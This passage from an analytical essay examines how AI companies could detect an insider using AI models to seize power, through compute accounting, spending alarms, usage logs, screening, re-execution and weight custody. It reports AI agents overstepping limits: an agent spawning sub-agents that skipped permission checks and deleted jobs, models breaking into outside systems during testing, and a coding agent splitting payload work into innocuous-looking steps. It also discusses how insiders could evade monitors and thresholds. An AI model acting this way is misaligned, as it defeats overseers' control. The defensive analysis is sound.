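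Normal use varies this much because agents let one person use far more tokens than they could by typing questions into a chatbot. An agent can work for hours on one instruction, and people can run several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, Codex accounted for 99.8% of employees' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most still use them sparingly.

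Comparing employees' spending with their own past spending works better, at least for the median researcher, whose use would rise twelvefold. But ordinary use has also been rising steeply. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI sets no limits on how much AI its staff may use. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than fiftyfold, and the median legal employee's rose thirteenfold. An alert for any employee whose use rose tenfold in half a year would have flagged a large part of the company.

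The increase isn't steady either, which makes it hard to correct for. In *Research acceleration*, a blog post about OpenAI's report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stays at about $150 to $165 into July and then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, alarms on individual spending are least reliable in the first weeks of internal deployment, when everybody's use jumps at once and outsiders may not know the model exists.

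The auditor could allow for this by comparing each person's increase with their colleagues'. A median researcher whose use suddenly rose to match the top tenth would then stand out, even in a month when everyone's use quadrupled. Misuse by people who already use AI heavily would still be hard to detect. The method would also flag people who had merely learned to run more agents, which is what their employers want. The Star reports that managers at Meta and Shopify have begun to consider AI use when they assess staff.

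Some heavy use has no good explanation and is still harmless. An employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked the company's top 250 users, and people started competing for titles such as "Token Legend". According to SemiAnalysis, some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. The dashboard closed two days after the press reported on the spending. An investigator following up alarms at Meta during that period would have found plenty of pointless computing, and real misuse could easily have looked the same.

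Any such alarm also depends on complete records and on knowing who was responsible for each request. OpenAI notes that its figures on coding agents cover most, but not all, of researchers' usage because the tools change so quickly. The illustrative organisation of 1,000 researchers uses at least 14 trillion tokens a month at the assumed price, so a 1% gap in its records would be at least 140 billion tokens, more than the whole campaign. Shared accounts also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a request. In Steinberger's case, one person's dashboard showed the work of three people and 100 agents.

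Spending alarms are still worth having because they cost little to run and could catch misuse by a junior employee whose job involves hardly any AI use. They may also become more useful as companies try to control costs. SemiAnalysis describes a shift toward giving employees budgets rather than encouraging them to use as many tokens as possible, and mentions that Uber used up its annual budget for two coding agents in four months.

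With a budget, people have to justify heavy use in advance, and an auditor can compare the stated reason with what they spent. An employee who needed an extra $200,000 would have to ask a manager, but a chief executive could probably approve the same amount for a confidential project without explaining it to anyone.

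## When misuse would need enough inference to be noticed

Using a model as a political adviser or to run a single persuasion campaign takes too little compute to notice. But someone who wants to take over a country may need more than advice. If their power comes from directing an enormous AI workforce, the number of chips needed to run it could be hard to overlook.

### A workforce instead of an adviser

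Forethought's most worrying scenarios involve huge numbers of AI systems. It argues that by 2030, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of expert-level copies, if each copy needs about as much computing as a human brain. One company could then direct more labour towards military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. The copies could also think faster than people. A copy that worked around the clock at ten times human speed would do a month's thinking in a day.

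In these scenarios, an insider uses the workforce to design weapons without human engineers who might expose the plan, or to break into many military systems at once. A thousand planners on 100 chips couldn't do either. The objection, then, is that the small estimates cover only the less dangerous misuse, and that a real bid for power would leave a large amount of compute unaccounted for.

An appendix to the same paper supports this. Forethought recommends rules against misuse even where many people can use the same model, if only a few of them have the inference compute needed to get its best results. Someone who can run a million copies has a large advantage over someone who can run ten. For AI research, it also recommends that no team or small group of executives have significantly more powerful capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute.

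The objection doesn't apply to AI soldiers and civil servants, which would work openly, so it mainly concerns secret preparation such as weapons design. A coup also doesn't always take overwhelming force. Forethought notes that some have succeeded with just a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### The crossover

At 50 tokens a second, one copy takes a tenth of an H100-equivalent, so

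copies that fit = unexplained H100-equivalents × 10

An account that leaves 5.9% of the reference developer's capacity unexplained therefore has room for about a million copies.

How much work the copies could do depends partly on how many tokens each task takes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens an AI used to complete each of 289 software and cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would need. It reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

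AISI's figure for a week looks high beside its other results. AISI also found that token use rises roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly, so a 40-hour week should take at most about 40 times as many tokens as an hour. That suggests tens or hundreds of millions of tokens. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The next table therefore assumes either 100 million or 1 billion tokens for a week of specialist work.

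| Unexplained share of capacity | H100-equivalents | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Full-time specialists, at 100 million tokens a week each | Full-time specialists, at 1 billion tokens a week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 17,000 | 5,100 | 510 |
| 1% | 17,000 | 170,000 | 51,000 | 5,100 |
| 5.9% | about 100,000 | 1 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |

The specialist columns give rough estimates. They leave out failed attempts, which would raise the totals, but they also count every token as needing the full amount of computing, although agents use many of their tokens to reread text, which takes less. The estimates apply only to work that models can already do.

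A more demanding model would reduce all these numbers. Forethought gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for an AI system that thinks at human speed, and a copy writing 50 tokens a second is at the bottom of that range. At 10^15 FLOP per second, each copy would occupy ten H100-equivalents, so the 5.9% remainder would have room for 10,000 copies, and a million copies would need almost six times the company's whole fleet. If superhuman strategy or engineering requires models of that size, the workforce objection is much stronger.

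### Advice, persuasion, hacking and weapons research

The amount of inference an insider's project needs depends more on its scale than on its subject. The examples below use the same range of 100 million to 1 billion tokens per specialist-week for both cyber work and weapons research.

| Aim | Illustrative scale | H100-equivalents for a month | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1,000 planners writing continuously | 100 | 0.006% |
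| One persuasion campaign | 10 million conversations in a month | 77 | 0.005% |
| Constant mass persuasion | A daily conversation with each of 100 million people | 23,000 | 1.4% |
| Large-scale cyber work | 10,000 projects, each a week's work for a specialist | 770 to 7,700 | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Weapons research | 100,000 full-time specialists | 33,000 to 330,000 | 1.9% to 19% |

Advice and the single campaign would fit into even the smallest remainder. The cyber projects might too, and would certainly fit into the 1% remainder. Constant mass persuasion would exceed 1%, but an insider who could reach 100 million people every day would probably be using the company's own product, where the conversations already count as customer use.

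Weapons research is the misuse most likely to be noticed. At the higher estimate of compute per worker, 100,000 AI specialists would use twice as much of the fleet as the hidden 90-day training run. That is still a small workforce, since Forethought's paper cites an estimate of 20 million full-time research and development workers worldwide. Matching them would take nearly four times the reference developer's fleet, even at the lower estimate of compute per worker. The most extreme version of the scenario therefore could not happen on today's chips, whether secretly or openly.

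These comparisons apply only to inference missing from the account. In the invented monthly account, a million undeclared copies would use 72 million chip-hours, nearly all of the 74 million idle chip-hours. This would raise the unexplained remainder from 12 million to 84 million, well beyond the worst-case error of 46 million. An auditor with those records would notice, though one who relied on power readings might not.

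If the insider booked the same work as internal inference, that entry would rise from 100 million to 172 million chip-hours and the remainder would stay at 12 million. An increase of 72% in one month is worth asking about, but it may have an innocent explanation. The median OpenAI researcher's output tokens rose more than fiftyfold in seven months, an average of at least 75% a month.

### What extra inference buys

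The workforce objection assumes that using more inference makes an insider more powerful, and for cyberattacks the evidence for this is fairly strong. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated targets, a corporate network that took 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that took seven. Performance rose log-linearly with inference compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens improved it by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and no plateau was observed. The person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains.

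Other tests show similar gains from larger token budgets. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on public software-engineering tests by about 25%. On mathematics and academic questions, where the largest budget was 5 million tokens, results improved by about 22%.

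AISI and the security company Irregular both found that recent models kept improving at large token budgets where older ones gained little. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Task length thus grew about sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold, a larger gain than "log-linear" might suggest.

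All these budgets are far below what an auditor could detect. At the standard conversion, a billion tokens take 556 chip-hours, less than one H100-equivalent running for a month. The 0.1% remainder could supply 2.2 trillion tokens in a month. None of these studies tested whether spending trillions of tokens on a single problem helps, so they can't show that an insider with one hard problem would need a detectable amount of compute.

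If one attack takes 100 million tokens, a thousand similar attacks on separate targets take about 100 billion, unless the model can reuse what it learned. More compute therefore lets the model work on proportionately more problems, even if it improves any single answer only slowly. An insider has the most reason to use a large amount of inference when they want to do many things at once, such as attacking thousands of systems or testing thousands of designs.

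### Where the returns flatten

Agents do run into limits on individual tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated the results using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

Repeated sampling, which means starting afresh each time and keeping the best result, gains exactly those 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. This is because a side with ten independent attempts at a problem should have a better answer than a side with one attempt ten times out of eleven. An agent that works on one attempt for longer can beat this baseline for a while, because it can learn from its mistakes. But in *When Agents Slow Down*, every system's rate of improvement eventually fell below the baseline. More tokens still helped throughout the measured range,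 but beyond that point starting new attempts was more efficient than continuing an old one.

New attempts help only if someone can recognise the best answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and found that lengthening a run eventually stopped improving results. With parallel attempts, a model could produce a good answer and then fail to choose it. This problem is especially likely with political plans, because nobody can test them in advance.

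AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra compute may also add little to persuasion, since choosing the best of many replies barely helped the leading commercial models.

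Even in cybersecurity, using more inference doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examined agents that investigate security incidents by searching computer logs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as agents based on DeepSeek's models. The extra tokens often went to further searches after the agent had already missed the crucial evidence. An insider whose AI strategist misreads the political situation could waste a lot of compute in the same way.

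Judgement can still improve with effort. *Proof of Time* (2026) had models assess scientific ideas using only evidence from before a cutoff date, then scored their answers against later events. Most models became much more accurate when agents could exchange 50 messages with their tools instead of 15. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. This task is closer to political forecasting than a coding test is, but the extra messages mainly gave agents more chances to gather and check evidence. The increase was also very small compared with moving from one chip to thousands.

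On current evidence, the workforce objection applies poorly to political strategy. Extra inference might help a planner read more documents and compare more options, but there is little reason to think a million planners would be much better than a thousand. Cyber operations and engineering have better feedback and can make good use of far more compute.

### Cheaper tasks and larger fleets

Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency breakthroughs could let a company do the same activity with less compute. As a fleet grows, a project that needs a fixed amount of compute also uses a smaller share of the fleet's total.

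Doing the work of a million copies initially takes 5.9% of the reference developer's capacity. The table shows how that share would change if the fleet doubled every year and the compute per task fell at each of four possible rates.

| Compute needed for the same work | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Halves each year | 1.5% | 0.4% |
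| Falls to a third each year | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Falls to a tenth each year | 0.3% | 0.01% |

The rates are illustrative. A yearly fall to a third matches the training-efficiency trend used in the earlier estimates, but inference efficiency could improve faster or slower.

The evidence is mixed on how fast the inference needed for a task is falling. AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which supports a rapid fall. But on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, newer models did worse than their predecessors. AISI also suspects that each task requires some minimum number of tokens, since even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens used more on tasks that take people longer. That minimum may change as models improve.

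Measurements of efficiency also depend on the amount of compute used. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient in training as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A rate measured on small jobs could therefore be badly wrong for large ones.

Prices are an even less reliable guide because they also reflect profit margins. A newer model's cost per task can also rise while its price per token falls, if it writes ten times as many tokens before it answers. The number of operations or chip-hours needed for the same result is more useful for compute accounting. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how this number changes from year to year, for inference as well as training.

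The disagreement matters more for how soon a project of a fixed size becomes invisible than for whether it does. Even with no improvement in efficiency, the million-copy project would fall to 1.5% of the fleet in two years if the company kept doubling its chips. As customer use grew, auditors would also have to search a larger and more variable background.

The insider may also become more ambitious. Chan and colleagues caution that efficiency figures show how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance, but not the highest level it can reach. AISI's results suggest that a better model can also give its user a reason to use more tokens, because it keeps improving at token budgets where an older model would have stopped improving.

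Competition could also offset the efficiency gains. A hacking campaign that works against today's defences may fail once the defenders run the same efficient models, and an insider would have to keep increasing the workforce to stay ahead. The workforce might then still take up a large share of the fleet. This applies to contests that depend on the amount of work done, such as finding software flaws before the other side fixes them, but much less to legal advice, where an insider may need only one good idea.

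### A threshold for large inference projects

An AI company could require special approval for any internal project that uses more than a set amount of inference. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month would cover the examples of weapons research and constant mass persuasion, and the cyber projects at their higher estimate. It would miss the planners, the single campaign and the cyber projects at their lower estimate.

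Such a rule need not overwhelm reviewers. In the invented account, internal inference uses about 139,000 H100-equivalents, so at most 139 projects could exceed a threshold of 1,000 at once. Lowering the threshold to 100 would just about reach the thousand planners, but up to 1,390 projects could then qualify. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers already spend more each month than 100 H100-equivalents would cost, so the lower threshold would mostly create paperwork for ordinary staff.

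The company would have to add up usage by project and by person, because separate copies of a model don't need the fast connections that a large training run needs. An insider could divide 10,000 H100-equivalents among 11 projects and keep each below 1,000. Agents working towards one goal might share files or messages, but that traffic would be small compared with the data exchanged in training.

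Regulators could use a much higher threshold based on the number of operations. A million copies would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. They would pass its estimate for GPT-5 in about two and a half months. Caputo's proposal to require reporting of inference that exceeds a model's training compute could therefore detect a workforce of this size, if it covered use by the developer's own staff. It would again have to add up compute across separate jobs.

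Forethought proposed requiring more sign-offs for compute-intensive AI research projects. The requirement arguably suits a large inference workforce better, because how much work the copies can do depends directly on the number of chips, whereas planting a secret loyalty may take almost none.

Extra sign-offs would also partly restore the need for other people's cooperation, which AI labour removes. A would-be ruler who no longer needs thousands of people to carry out orders would still need several people to release the chips, and any of them could refuse or ask what the project is for. Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if the means were easily available. Having to persuade several colleagues might stop some of them.

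The approvals offer little protection if every approver reports to the insider. A chief executive could describe weapons research as a confidential engineering project, choose compliant reviewers or declare an emergency. At least one approver should answer to the board or to someone outside the company, and the chief executive should not be able to waive the rule alone. Forethought argues more generally that a leader will find it harder to remove a safeguard that barely slows legitimate work, which is a reason to set the threshold high enough that few projects need approval.

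Approvers can only judge the purpose they are given. An executive who gets 20,000 chips to run agents that look for flaws in the company's own software could use the same agents to look for flaws in a government's software. Someone would have to look at what the agents did to find out.

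## Usage logs, access rules and review of requests

A usage log records the text of each request, who sent it and when, which model received it, and what the model returned. The text often shows what an insider wanted from the model, which the number of chips in use can't show. Unlike a record of compute use, the log is useful only if someone reads and understands it.

### From a request to a reviewer

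A log that could expose an insider depends on five steps:

1. The company ties every request to a person. If an agent sends the request, the record leads back to whoever started the agent.
2. The server writes the request and the answer to the log before it releases the answer, so nobody gets output without leaving a record.
3. The log's storage makes later changes visible.
4. A screening model reads the entries and flags possible misuse.
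5. A reviewer who knows the user's duties reads the flagged entries and decides whether to ask questions.

The first step fails if the log identifies only an account or an API key. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A log that recorded only the key would have attributed the contractors' requests to the key's rightful holder.

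For the third step, a company can link its log entries by including in each one a fingerprint of the entry before it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from text, and changing one letter gives a completely different number. Someone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later fingerprints, and the last one would no longer match a copy that, say, a board member had saved. This method exposes changes and deletions, but it can't expose a request that was never logged.

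The log also needs to keep the text itself, not just the screening model's verdicts. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges from its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic had retained transcripts, so it could screen them afterwards. Apart from deliberate safety testing, that review flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

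### What developers screen

Anthropic was already running automatic checks on internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, when it published a pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025). Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to July 15, describes a larger system that reviews records after the event. The share it reviews depends on the kind of use. The last two columns of the table assume that the system picks requests independently and at random.

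| Internal use | Share screened | Chance of screening at least one of 50 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | All | 100% | 1 |
| Potentially serious actions by common coding agents | 25% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 92% | 59 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 10% | 1,500 |
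| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 1% | 15,000 |

An insider's request for political advice in an ordinary chat would probably fall into the bottom row or outside the table. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the report at length. The company logs most of the excluded traffic, so somebody could still search it later.

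The monitors are also designed for a different problem, which is a model misbehaving on its own in ways such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the assigned task, weakening security or evading observation. A model that drafted an illegal plan for its user would be doing what the user intended, so a monitor built to catch disobedience might not flag it.

OpenAI reports higher coverage of its coding agents. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of that traffic escapes monitoring, mainly in custom or local set-ups. For the illustrative organisation of 1,000 researchers, which uses at least 14 trillion tokens a month, 0.1% would be 14 billion tokens. The persuasion campaign's 100 billion tokens would exceed that amount, but the tokens used by about 100 of the 1,000 planners would not. The figure also covers coding agents, which most people would not use to plan a campaign.

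Exemptions from logging and monitoring can matter more than average coverage. Anthropic's report describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log or automatically monitor. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone, but a political plan made with AI would leave no such damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

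Records also help only if someone reads them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the separate incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during testing. The office noted that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

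Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. The Anthropic Frontier Safety Roadmap sets January 1, 2027, as the target for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. That goal comes much closer to what this problem requires, although a private political project may not count as "AI development".

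### A tiny share does not defeat sampling

The campaign disappears from a compute account because it is so small compared with everything else. Random sampling of requests doesn't have this weakness. If a share p of requests is misuse and an auditor draws n requests at random, then

chance of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the campaign's requests, an auditor needs to sample about 3 ÷ p requests at random, where p is the campaign's share of all requests. If p is 0.015%, the campaign's share of OpenAI's API tokens, the auditor needs 20,000 requests. If p is 0.33%, which is more realistic for a campaign among staff requests, about 900 are enough. These sample sizes hardly depend on the total number of requests, so they would work for a company with a million requests or a trillion.

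These figures treat a share of tokens as a share of requests, which understates how visible the campaign is. With six exchanges in each conversation, the campaign sends 60 million requests of about 1,700 tokens each. The requests in Steinberger's coding project averaged 79,000 tokens. If the other traffic were like that, a campaign with 0.33% of the tokens would account for about 14% of the requests, and an auditor would need to draw only about 20 requests. Planners that write for hours on one instruction would be harder to find by sampling requests, so an auditor should also draw a second sample in which a request's chance of selection is proportional to its length.

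Drawing a request is only half of the task, because the reader still has to recognise it as misuse. If r is the chance of recognition,

requests needed ≈ 3 ÷ (p × r)

A reader who recognises one campaign message in ten would need to review 200,000 requests if the campaign accounts for 0.015% of them. A single message to a voter can look like an ordinary person's opinion, so the recognition rate r could easily be that low. It would be much higher if the log also kept the campaign operator's instructions to the model, because the operator would have to state whom to persuade and of what.

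Sampling requests is a poor way to catch someone who only wants advice. The illustrative organisation's 14 trillion tokens a month amount to about 177 million requests of 79,000 tokens each. If 50 of those requests concern a plan to seize power, the auditor would have to sample over 10 million at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

Screening everything would be simpler. Under the standard conversion, a screening model a tenth the size of the main model could read 14 trillion tokens in a month on about 1,100 H100-equivalents, or 0.06% of the reference developer's fleet. Any company that takes the risk seriously could spare that much compute.

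### Fifty innocent people for each guilty one

Screening everything produces false alarms. Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is misusing a model. Once a month, a screening model judges each person's requests. It catches 99% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

innocent people flagged = 4,999 × 1% ≈ 50

guilty people flagged = 1 × 99% ≈ 1

Only about 2% of the people the screen flags have done anything wrong. An investigator who treated a flag as proof would accuse 50 colleagues for each real culprit, and the screen would raise about 50 more false alarms the next month.

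Judging requests one at a time is worse, because a screen that wrongly flagged 1% of the illustrative organisation's 177 million monthly requests would give reviewers 1.8 million false alarms a month. Anthropic's control researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) a week. To keep false alarms near 50 a week, the screen could wrongly flag only about one request in a million.

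Anthropic uses a second, stricter screen to remove common kinds of false alarm before a person reviews the alerts. thezvi reports that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If a similar filter worked as well on the 5,000 staff, it would leave fewer than one innocent person flagged each month, but the chance of catching the misuser could fall from 99% to below 50%.

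### Patterns over many sessions

A plan may consist of many requests that each look harmless. IT Brief UK describes a coding agent at OpenAI that split the work of building a payload into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic. The agent later switched to an approach that followed the rules. A person could spread a project over months in the same way, and a screen that judged each request separately would miss it.

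Adding up weak evidence for each person works better than judging requests one at a time. Suppose a screen flags 5% of a misuser's requests and 1% of anyone else's. It is almost useless for judging a single request, but after 200 requests each, the misuser will have about ten flags and a typical colleague about two. The company can then choose how many flags should lead to a review.

| Flags that lead to a review | Innocent people reviewed, out of 5,000 | Chance of catching the misuser |
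|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | About 5 | 79% |
| 10 or more | About 0.2 | 55% |

The calculation assumes that innocent people are flagged at random, but they won't be. A member of the policy team who writes about elections every day could collect ten flags in a week, so the company has to compare each person with others who do similar work. It also has to link each person's accounts.

A company can add up evidence only if it keeps the records for long enough. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly because cyber campaigns and weapons projects can look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Thirty days would cover the one-month campaign but only the last part of a plan that took a year. A company has more freedom with its own staff's requests than with those of customers who have asked it to keep nothing, so it could keep internal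 logs for years.

Anthropic also aims to automate investigations of patterns across many users and interactions by January 2027. It will start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Investigators have more experience recognizing such attacks than anyone has recognizing AI-assisted coups.

### Requests that look like lawful politics

Much of what an insider might ask looks like the ordinary work of lobbyists and policy teams, so a screen that flagged every political topic would constantly flag these people too. Flagging only open mentions of a coup would miss any insider who worded requests carefully.

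A reviewer can first check whether a request fits the person's job, which is easier to establish than whether its politics are legitimate. An infrastructure engineer who has a model write to thousands of voters is acting outside their duties, and the reviewer can ask about that. If staff also had to register political projects in advance, the reviewer could compare requests with the stated purpose, and an unregistered project would breach company rules whatever its aim.

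Checking whether requests fit a user's job works least well for the people whose misuse would matter most. A chief executive has a plausible reason to ask about almost anything, including elections, military procurement and the weaknesses of regulators. Reviewers would have to examine the requests in more detail, for example to see whether the executive is seeking ways around a court or asking the model to keep something from the board. Even then, they would sometimes be unable to tell whether a request was misuse.

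Reviewing requests also reduces staff privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, pay disputes and how to report their employer, and some will do so at work whatever the rules are. If they expect a manager to read their questions, they may turn to unlogged tools, which makes the log less complete. An executive with unrestricted access to the log could also use it to find employees who are preparing to report him.

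OpenAI's monitor reads whole conversations, including the model's written reasoning, but passes on only those that appear problematic. A company could go further by showing reviewers a person's role but not their name until a second reviewer agrees that the case is serious. It could also log the reviewers' own searches. These measures make the log harder to misuse, but a company can't promise that nobody will be able to read what employees write without giving up on detecting the purpose of their requests.

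### Matching the log to the machines

All of this depends on the requests being in the log, and here compute accounting becomes useful again. The machines that serve a model should have done about as much work as the logged tokens require:

unlogged tokens ≈ (compute performed ÷ compute per token) − logged tokens

The auditor is now testing whether the inference entry matches the text in the log, rather than looking for undeclared work. An entry clearly too large for the logged text suggests that someone used the model without leaving a record. The insider's requests are either in the log, where someone might read them, or missing from it, which adds to the mismatch.

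The comparison requires measuring the work the machines did, not the hours the company reserved them for. It also requires separate figures for the compute used per token of input, output and reused text. An auditor could obtain these figures by replaying a sample of logged requests on an identical machine.

Suppose the auditor can predict the machines' work to within 1% and, as before, raises an alarm at three standard errors. The smallest unlogged use the auditor can detect then depends on how many machines the comparison covers.

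| Machines compared with their logs | H100-equivalents | Smallest detectable unlogged use, in chips | In tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internal inference | 139,000 | 4,200 | 5.4 trillion |
| A separate pool for one model | 10,000 | 300 | 390 billion |
| A small restricted pool | 1,000 | 30 | 39 billion |
| One eight-chip server | 8 | 0.24 | 310 million |

An unlogged campaign needs 77 chips, which the auditor would notice in a restricted pool of 1,000 chips but not in one of 10,000. Unlogged advice would escape detection in every row, since even 310 million tokens amount to more than 230 million words. An accuracy of 1% is also optimistic for a physical measurement.

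Counting the answers that leave the servers could be far more precise than measuring compute, because software can count answers exactly, while compute measurements have a margin of error. A company could have its servers digitally sign every answer, have the network block unsigned answers, and log every signature, so that even a single unlogged answer would be a discrepancy.

Part of this exists. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures had already exposed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company did this mainly to detect tampering with its models, and the announcement doesn't mention blocking unsigned answers or comparing the signatures with a usage log. Such a system would also miss anyone who ran a copy of the model on servers outside it.

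### Running logged requests again

An auditor also needs to know whether the log's entries are true. Someone could have replaced the text of an exchange before it entered the log, or recorded the wrong model. Re-execution tests this in three steps:

1. The company commits to the log by handing over its latest fingerprint, and the auditor then picks entries at random.
2. The auditor gives the recorded request to a trusted copy of the declared model, with the same settings.
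3. The auditor compares the result with the recorded answer.

The trusted copy may not reproduce a recorded answer exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. Occasionally this changes one token, and the rest of the answer then changes too. It is more reliable to feed the recorded answer into the trusted copy and check whether the model would plausibly have produced each token. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process the whole answer at once.

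Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains the company's interest in such checks. Sophisticated attackers might one day modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals, and verifying that outputs came from a specific set of weights would considerably reduce that threat. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that performs this check on inference in its live service. Its announcement gives no rates for missed tampering or false alarms. The only published result is the glitch that the signatures caught, which is weak evidence of how the check would perform against a determined insider.

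By the sampling formula, if 1% of the log were falsified, a sample of 300 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If only 0.015% were falsified, the auditor would need to sample 20,000 entries for the same probability. Re-running those at 79,000 tokens each would take about 880 chip-hours, or about five weeks on one H100-equivalent, so the compute required is not the obstacle.

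False alarms might be a problem. If the check wrongly rejected one honest entry in 1,000, the auditor would have to investigate 20 innocent mismatches along with, on average, three real ones. Re-execution also can't find requests missing from the log, so the comparison with the machines still determines the smallest unlogged use that can be detected.

### Joint approval and custody of the weights

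The company's server logs cover only the copies of a model that run on those servers. Someone who put a copy on a single eight-chip server elsewhere could run 80 planners around the clock, if the model fits into that server's memory. Those eight chips equal 0.0005% of the reference developer's fleet, and the company's logs would not record their use. The company therefore has to know where every copy of the weights is.

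An inventory would list each copy of a model with its fingerprint, its location, the people who can load it and the date on which they must delete it. It has to include modified versions, above all those without guardrails. It should also include the small sets of added weights that low-rank adaptation produces, because one of these might be enough to strip the refusals from an otherwise safe model.

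To control who can load a copy of a model, the company would encrypt the weights and release the key only when two people agree. For a model without guardrails, the two approvers should come from different parts of the company and approve its use for a particular purpose, on a particular group of machines, until a set date. The model would then run only on servers that log everything, and reviewers could read a larger share of its requests than of ordinary traffic. Few people need such a model, so waiting for approval would delay few projects.

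Anthropic already requires two-party approval for access to weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists this among ten security controls, which also include hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The limit protects weights better than text, because a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte and takes time to copy out, whereas a 200-page plan takes up less than a megabyte.

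Anthropic's current security standard covers criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but expressly excludes sophisticated insiders. The company also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from its public report. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such accidents are easier to prevent than deliberate misuse by someone who knows the system and has the authority to request an exception.

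### Models that refuse or raise an alert

A model can refuse a harmful request before anyone reads a log. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how models should behave. Models that do AI research should also refuse to get around security or insert secret loyalties. These refusals hinder an insider who has access only to the ordinary version of the model, and each one adds a log entry that a reviewer can follow up.

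A rule that bans only illegal acts would miss much of the preparation for seizing power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers want a model that replaces senior staff to follow ethical constraints as well as the law. Management overrules them, arguing that this would harm productivity. The model then carries out legal but unethical instructions, some of which later make a coup possible. A broad ban on political help, however, would obstruct legitimate work.

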